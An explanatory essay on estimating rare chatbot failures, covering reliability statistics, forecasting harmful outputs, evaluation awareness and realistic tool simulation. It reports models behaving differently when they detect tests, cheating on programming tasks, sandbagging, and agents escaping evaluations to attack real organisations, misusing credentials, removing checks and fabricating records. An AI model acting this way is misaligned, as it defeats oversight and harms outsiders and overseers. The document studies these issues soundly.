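Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In the first of six programs they examined, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

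Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that are rarely used. If a program receives only one input a month, testers who can run an input in a tenth of a second could reach the same standard in 16 days. Fast testing helps much less with a chatbot, because people have so many conversations with it. Someone also has to judge each reply, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

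Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a person should believe after a long run without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program and has watched it work for *t₀* hours, they calculate that the chance of it working for another *t* hours is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will last another 1,000. The observer would have to watch for a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. The same formula works for conversations. After 1 million conversations without a failure, the chance that the next 100 million will also have none is about 1%.

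An observer could start with a better opinion of the program, but most of the final confidence would then come from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, they have to believe it before testing begins.

A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a company's method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of success. After five successes in five projects, that probability is 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

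Fixing a failure makes the earlier trials less informative, because they tested the old version and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Later fixes also usually improve reliability less, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A developer that retrains a chatbot after finding a failure faces the same problems, perhaps in a worse form, because training on one kind of answer can change others.

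Engineers still use statistical testing despite these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating the most critical software, though the standard's drafters recognise that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Engineers in other fields can sometimes load a part beyond its normal limit and, if it holds, conclude that it will be safe under less strain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under general stress. Researchers can partly get around this problem with language models. A model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, so they can sometimes measure how likely a harmful reply was even when the model wrote a harmless one.

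### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in far more prompts than they had tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. **Measure the risk of each test prompt.** For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many replies to the same prompt or, if they are interested in one exact reply, calculate its probability directly.
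2. **Convert each probability to a score.** The score is −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. It spreads out the very small probabilities so that the researchers can compare them.
3. **Fit a line to the ten highest scores.** For each of these scores, the researchers find the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high. They plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score and fit a straight line.
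4. **Extend the line.** To forecast the riskiest of *n* prompts, they read off the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed.
5. **Convert the score back to a probability.**

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89 for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, which is a probability of about 2%. A developer that sampled one reply to each of its 1,000 test prompts might well have seen no failures.

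To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of this work, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one particular sentence containing harmful instructions, which takes much less computation than sampling replies.

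The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

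The researchers also forecast the probability that at least one reply in a whole deployment would contain the harmful sentence. This probability could be high even when no single prompt was very risky, because many small risks add up. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would make the instructions useful. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The forecasts were probably closer partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room to be wrong by a factor of thousands.

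The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested prompts. Statistical theory gives some reason to expect this, since the highest values in large samples often follow one of a few standard patterns. But the researchers assumed one of those patterns and fitted the line to only ten points. They checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, whereas a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many. The method also can't predict failures unrelated to the tested prompts. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, for example, tests with ordinary prompts may give no hint of it.

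The other essential assumption is that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Users who discover a new use for the model break this assumption. So does an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something new, and who may find a prompt riskier than the forecast after relatively few attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts from live conversations after release, which would help with gradual changes in use but less with a sudden attack.

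### Making failures more common on purpose

Measuring each prompt's risk by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when the risk is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a method that needs less. They first showed that checking one reply per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models and used another model to judge the replies. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

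The judge's mistakes may account for part of those increases. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would have about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

To estimate small risks with fewer samples, the researchers used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They first made an unsafe version of each model, one less likely to refuse, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies sampled.

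Suppose the unsafe version gives 200 harmful replies out of 1,000, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 replies sampled gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. If the researchers had sampled 1,000 replies from the original model instead, they would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

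In the experiments, this method gave about the same estimates as direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to measure a risk of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, on small sets of prompts that invited them. It reduced the number of replies needed most for sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two in these models.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. They could therefore confirm estimates of around 1 in 10,000 but not their much lower published estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

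The accuracy of the estimates depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has an unusual way of causing harm that the adjustment doesn't make more common, the sample will probably contain no examples of it and the estimate will be too low. The researchers reduced this risk by blending the two models and by letting the original finish replies that the unsafe version had begun, but neither step guarantees that a sample of practical size will include every kind of failure.

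Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a request. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A developer that tested only the original wording would have missed the higher risk.

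Angell and colleagues therefore also forecast the risk across many requests. If 0.1% of requests have a risk above some limit, the chance of getting at least one of them in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. They made such forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests and found them reliable for the remaining 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the requests at random, so wordings of the same question could end up in both groups. The forecasts would be less trustworthy if users began asking about different subjects.

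A company can use the method on its own models, but outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude because it requires access to the model's internal workings. The researchers tested it only on single requests to models that don't write a chain of thought. They describe how it could extend to longer conversations, which would also require a realistic simulation of the user.

### When nobody can find an example

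Importance sampling still depends on finding some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied what a developer might do when it finds none. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, that always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They tried to estimate how often random text would lead a model to choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, the researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of random text, but they allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

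Researchers have tried importance sampling on the inputs, which means searching for text that makes the rare output more likely and then correcting for the search. They have also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare output. It records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output.

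Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, it fails if its search finds no examples, because its estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. A search would therefore find no input that gives a particular code, even though anyone could estimate how often that code appears by treating the codes as random.

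The method that recombines activity avoids the search but assumes that the two parts vary independently. If a failure requires unusual values in both parts, and those values occur together more often than they would by chance, the estimate will be too low. Wu and Hilton used random strings instead of real conversations and looked for a single word or piece of a word, so their results are still far from a forecast of harmful advice. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uses their recombination method as a baseline for a new technique that searches a model's internal activity for rare events. It also warns that finding a failure does not establish its probability.

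### Attackers and new uses

A failure rate measures how often a model fails on a particular mix of inputs, but attackers don't choose their inputs from that mix. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. An attacker who finds a prompt that works every time can post it online, and a failure that ordinary users would almost never have caused can become common within hours.

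Wu and Hilton suggest estimating risk over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter in use. Developers would then look for any sign that a catastrophe was possible, however improbable. To avoid false alarms, they would have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

New uses are harder to allow for. Williams and colleagues propose that future simulations include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct the results for this, as in importance sampling. They acknowledge that this would not reveal risks that past conversations don't elicit.

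## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

A test result is valid if it also holds in use. For example, a test finding that a model praises 4% of weak business plans is valid if the model also praises about 4% of comparable plans from real users. Running more test conversations makes the 4% more precise, but even 10 million conversations could give a misleading result if the model behaves differently with real users.

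A model can behave differently in use than it did under test for several reasons. It may recognise the test and change its behaviour. The tools and computer systems in the test may respond differently from those it will use after release. Testers may also miss abilities that users find later.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers study whether a model can tell tests from real conversations when asked, whether it writes in its chain of thought that it seems to be in a test, and whether that belief changes its behaviour. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently.

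*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested nine leading models by showing them 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

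Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Every judge, whichever company had made it, tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a real conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the verdicts, when it should have explained none. The verdicts may therefore depend partly on writing style.

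Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. First, they gave each full transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. Second, they had monitors search the chains of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Third, the monitors looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the work.

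| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Chain of thought contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

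Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real figures. The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention a test in its chain of thought 2.7 times per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

The comparison was easier than a real forecast in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was regenerating replies in conversations where it had also written the other replies. In a forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new one might notice the difference. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, the judges' verdicts still depended on which family of models had written the original. They recommend testing a model on conversations from its own family.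 OpenAI already does this, but an outsider who tests Claude on old ChatGPT conversations cannot.

### Recognition without a statement

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, yet it mentioned alignment tests in at most about a quarter of its chains of thought. A developer that counts only these mentions will therefore miss most of the tests the model could recognise.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six openly available models internally recognise tests. It used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real users' prompts. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The probe's score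 for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would show awareness, with a correlation below 0.19.

That correlation could not have been high in any case, because so few replies mentioned a test. The test prompts also differed from the real ones in topic, style and length, though Heidari and colleagues built the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test. They still seem right in their main conclusion that a model's silence about testing is poor evidence that it has noticed nothing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives the same warning, after finding almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed. A monitor that reads a model's output will miss anything the model acts on but never writes down.

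In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He expects later models to do this better and mention it less, partly because the difference will be too obvious to need working out.

### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can't tell whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing replies that mention a test with replies that don't. A crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test and is easy to refuse, so a model might mention testing and refuse without one causing the other. Researchers therefore try to change the model's awareness while keeping the request the same.

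One approach is steering, which means strengthening or weakening patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to weaken patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 produced only "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models but had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

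Steering experiments have a weakness, because the patterns that represent "this is a test" may overlap with those that make a model refuse. Weakening them would then reduce refusals directly, whatever the model believed about being in a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, investigated this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

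1. They identified the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changed most when the model wrote sentences about being in a test.
2. They held these neurons at the average level they had when the model was writing about other things. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. With more fixed, it also refused fewer harmful requests.
3. They looked at questions where the model had not mentioned a test either before or after the change. With 30,000 neurons fixed, refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing as many randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.
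4. They repeated the change but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly influences refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals.

From these results, Feng and colleagues estimate that removing the written statements accounts for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and possibly none of it. About half came from the neurons' direct influence on refusal. Unstated awareness could explain at most 39–47%, and other internal changes may account for some of that. The method also stopped three versions of another open model, OLMo 3, from mentioning tests, but the researchers analysed the effect on refusals only in QwQ-32B. That analysis still gives reason to suspect that earlier steering experiments overstated the effect of awareness.

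A simpler approach is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports trying this on a task that measures how much models' own values bias their answers. Starting each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour greatly reduced the bias. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not already recognised the test, since otherwise the note would have given them no new information. However, a model that only half suspected a test might also react to the note.

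*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested a similar note on two Anthropic models, adding one line to a programming task that tempts models to cheat, which said that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is a poor guide to how this model behaves elsewhere. The work took only a couple of days, though, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

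### When awareness makes a model look worse

In most of these experiments, awareness of being tested made models look safer than they were. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. All six models they studied were worse at respecting warnings in a safety test than in comparable situations from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

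The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. But what they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material. In the latter case, they presumably took the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. The tests and real cases were only roughly matched, and there were only six models, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

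An experiment on another open model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model complied with a request more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The gap was 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had steered the model.

The correction for a model's awareness of being tested might therefore have to go in either direction, and it could differ from one test to the next, so a developer can't assume that every model is somewhat worse than it looks in tests.

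A measure of a model's awareness that it is being tested provides little information by itself, as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity in transcripts from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript for this awareness. The judge found that awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Anthropic models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed or by how much. The objection seems right, because the audit was too favourable if awareness made the model more careful in those transcripts, but may have been too harsh if awareness led the model to misread what the auditors wanted.

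Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but that may not work for long. According to Infobae, OpenAI thinks an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers can also try to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles. It allows Claude to point out a suspected test but advises it to act as though the consequences may be real. Invariance would make it harmless for a model to recognise a test, but developers would still have to check that the training had worked. They could tell the model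 it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, or compare its behaviour before and after release.

### What a low recognition rate leaves open

Suppose a developer finds that a model labels simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones. This is good news, but the model could still behave differently in the two settings.

The rate is an average, and the few conversations that matter most may be the ones the model recognises as tests. If one conversation in 1,000 gave the model a chance to misuse a password, and the model always recognised the test from the simulated password system, the overall rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Yet the developer could not rely on the simulation to learn how the model treats passwords. OpenAI's figures of 5.1% and 5.4% don't rule out a difference of this kind.

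A model can also behave differently under test without detecting the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a strategic model, which pursues different aims when it detects a test, from a fragile one, which behaves differently because the test prompts are unlike those it receives in use. For example, a question in perfect grammar might get a better answer than the same question with typing errors. If test writers make fewer typing errors than users, the results will then be too favourable.

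OpenAI's largest forecasting error, on calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, probably came from differences in software rather than from the model's awareness of being tested. Simulated conversations had looked real to GPT-5.2, but that was not enough to make the forecast accurate.

### Tools and the outside world

Agents are especially hard to test realistically because their actions depend on, and can change, things outside the conversation. Suppose an employee asked an agent in January to find out why a program was crashing. The agent read four files, ran the program, found a faulty setting and corrected it. In April, the agent's developer wants to know how a new model would handle the same request.

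Replaying the recording isn't enough, because the new model may open a fifth file whose contents the recording doesn't show. If the model runs the program, the result depends on code that colleagues have since rewritten. A website that was down in January may be working again. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent's task can involve hundreds of such steps, and each one can take the new model further from the recorded path.

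The developer could instead connect the new model to the company's real systems, but then the test might cause the harm it was meant to predict. For example, a model that tends to delete data without permission could delete the company's data during the test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator, which was based on GPT-5.4, four kinds of help:

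- **The original task record.** If the new model issues a command that the old one also issued, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures, such as a lost connection. These are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on an isolated copy and report what actually happens.
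- **A database of past commands and responses.** This shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

To test the result, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4-based model two versions of the last part of a task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, but 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50%.

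This is a large improvement, but the 49.5% result means only that one model could not tell the difference, and a more capable one might. The researchers also chose tasks for which they had a complete copy of the code, so the result may not hold for work that depends mainly on email, payments or customer records. Since publishing the result, OpenAI has warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal a test even when the conversation is real, according to Infobae.

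Realism matters only as a means to accurate forecasts, so the researchers also ran a more direct check. They had GPT-5.4 redo its own past tasks in the simulator and compared how often it misbehaved there with how often it had misbehaved originally. OpenAI says the rates agreed "just about, within error bars". This suggests that the simulated tools did not greatly distort GPT-5.4's behaviour, but it can't show how they would affect a newer model that tries things GPT-5.4 never did.

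### When a test harms outsiders

In 2026, agents that were supposed to be confined to tests broke into the systems of real organisations. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the attack of 11–13 July to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

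METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. In this extreme case of metagaming, reasoning about the test led agents to attack a company that had no part in it.

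Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's report of the disclosure.

The testers in these cases wrongly predicted that the agents could not reach anything outside the exercise. A developer therefore needs to test the barriers around a dangerous evaluation before putting a capable model inside them. The harm also fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part, so a developer can't treat the risks of testing as its own alone.

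Developers cannot easily tell from these incidents how agents will behave in ordinary use. Few customers ask an agent to practise hacking, so such attacks might be much rarer after release. Li and colleagues also point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that mistook a real company for part of an exercise could do serious damage for the same reason. However, the agents did this damage using access that their developers had given them by mistake, and customers make configuration mistakes too.

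Stricter isolation would protect outsiders but make tests less realistic, because an agent that finds every website unreachable has a strong clue that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute avoided part of this problem in its exercises with GPT-6 Astra by simulating the outside targets too, so it could count attacks on them without putting a real organisation at risk.

### What testers fail to bring out

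A model may also do less in a test than it could, because the testers have not found the right way to ask. Users then discover the ability after release, as they did when they found that GPT-3 solved more problems if prompted to work step by step. New software can also increase what a model can do after release. A model that fails a task with only a text window may succeed a year later, without further training, when someone connects it to a search engine and lets it check its own work.

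In research on evaluation awareness, for example, Needham and colleagues asked every model whether a transcript came from a test, using the same five wordings of the question. They had chosen these largely because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues suspected that other models might need different questions, so they wrote 20 and, for each model, tried every combination of up to five on a small set of transcripts. They then tested the best combination on other transcripts.

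When each model had its own questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.91, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.82. The fixed questions had understated the models' ability by up to 0.08, so a model that would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation 90 times in 100 could appear to do so only 82 times. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing, and a tester could not have predicted which models would improve. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes left another scoring close to chance.

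A tester who had used only the fixed questions would have underestimated how well some models recognise tests, and might then have trusted their other test results too much. The newer figures may also be too low, because Li and colleagues only prompted the models and did not train them further.

A model's success on a test is stronger evidence that it has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. One real success shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, but to show that it cannot, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool, time limit and number of attempts that anyone might try. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misunderstood the format, run out of time or deliberately done badly (sandbagging).

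More attempts don't solve this problem the way a larger sample helps to measure a failure rate. The rule of three works because a tester can randomly sample the kind of conversations the model will have in use, but nobody can randomly sample prompting techniques that haven't been invented yet. If one method fails 3,000 times, the tester knows that it rarely works but has learned much less about the next method.

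Successes need checking too, because the answer may have been in the model's training data, the grader may have made a mistake, or the model may have exploited a weakness in the test. A tester can settle the matter by investigating the particular success, but has no such event to investigate when an ability never appears.

OpenAI now has auditing agents use large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, they have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that stood in their way, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. Each finding shows that the model can behave this way under some conditions. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access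 and resources, and do not indicate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An auditor with more computing power might find problems that the first one missed.

A developer can make a negative result more informative by describing the effort behind it. Instead of "the model cannot do this", the developer can write "the model failed in 500 attempts, with these tools, these prompts and two hours for each attempt", which readers can check and improve on. The result goes out of date when the developer gives the model a new tool, even if the model has not changed.

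## In what sense imperfection is unavoidable

No chatbot is perfect, but people who say this may mean any of four things. They may mean that some error is mathematically certain, that developers cannot rule out error by testing, that developers cannot remove it with present methods, or that developers know how to remove it but are unwilling to accept the drawbacks.

### Four claims and their evidence

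Suppose a chatbot must name a date whenever a user asks for someone's birthday. If the birthday isn't in its training text and it has no other source, it can only guess, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Some error is then **mathematically certain**. Establishing a claim like this takes a proof and evidence that the proof's assumptions hold for the chatbot in question. Here the assumption is that the chatbot must give a date, so the claim doesn't apply to a chatbot that may say it doesn't know.

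An error may also be unavoidable for only one design. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If they are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. No engineer could have removed this error from a trigram model, but a modern model can avoid it because it uses the whole sentence.

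Developers cannot rule out errors by testing, even if the chatbot would never make one. By the rule of three, a chatbot that gets through 3,000 random conversations without a failure may never fail, or may fail in nearly 100 of every 100,000 conversations. This uncertainty in what the developer knows follows from the number and source of the test conversations, and doesn't show that the chatbot will ever fail.

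OpenAI has made its models much better at ignoring instructions hidden in web pages, but some attacks on GPT-6 Astra still succeeded. If nobody can do better, then developers **cannot remove this error with present methods**. Such a claim is based on capable teams having tried and failed, and it can go out of date. For example, in 2025 DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its chain of thought, finds the single D.

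Finally, a developer may **decline to pay for a remedy**. Suppose a second model could catch nine in ten wrong drug doses by checking every medical answer, but would double the cost of those answers. A company that leaves it out has accepted errors it could have avoided. A trial of the remedy would show that the errors were avoidable, provided it measured the errors removed, the added cost, the delays and any useful answers lost.

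A remark like "all models make mistakes" could refer to any of the four claims, so listeners may confuse a decision about cost with a law of mathematics.

### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model will make some kinds of false statement at a predictable rate, even if everything in its training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where, which a model can't work out from anything else it has read. Kalai and colleagues later restated the result using birthdays as the example.

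The proof applies to models that are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to make a model calibrated because it rewards accurate prediction of text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, always correctly. In 20 million of those mentions, the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text.
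2. The share of observations that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. (The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.) So if someone collected more text of the same kind, about 20% of its birthday mentions would concern people whose birthdays were missing from the training text.
3. A calibrated model imitates that pattern. When it writes about birthdays, about 20% of its statements concern birthdays it has never seen.
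4. Each missing person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and nothing in the training text favours the true one. The model is therefore wrong in 364/365 of these statements, which makes about 19.9% of all its statements about birthdays false.

The theorem in the 2025 paper also allows for chance, imperfect calibration and models that sometimes decline to answer. For birthdays, it guarantees with at least 99% probability that

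error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, *N* is the number of mentions, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* at 20%, 100 million mentions and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. With 1 million mentions it is 7.7%, and with 100,000 the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. By contrast, *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of Kalai and Vempala's own bounds, which rests on weaker assumptions, guarantees nothing once the training text is too large compared with the number of possible statements the model has not seen.

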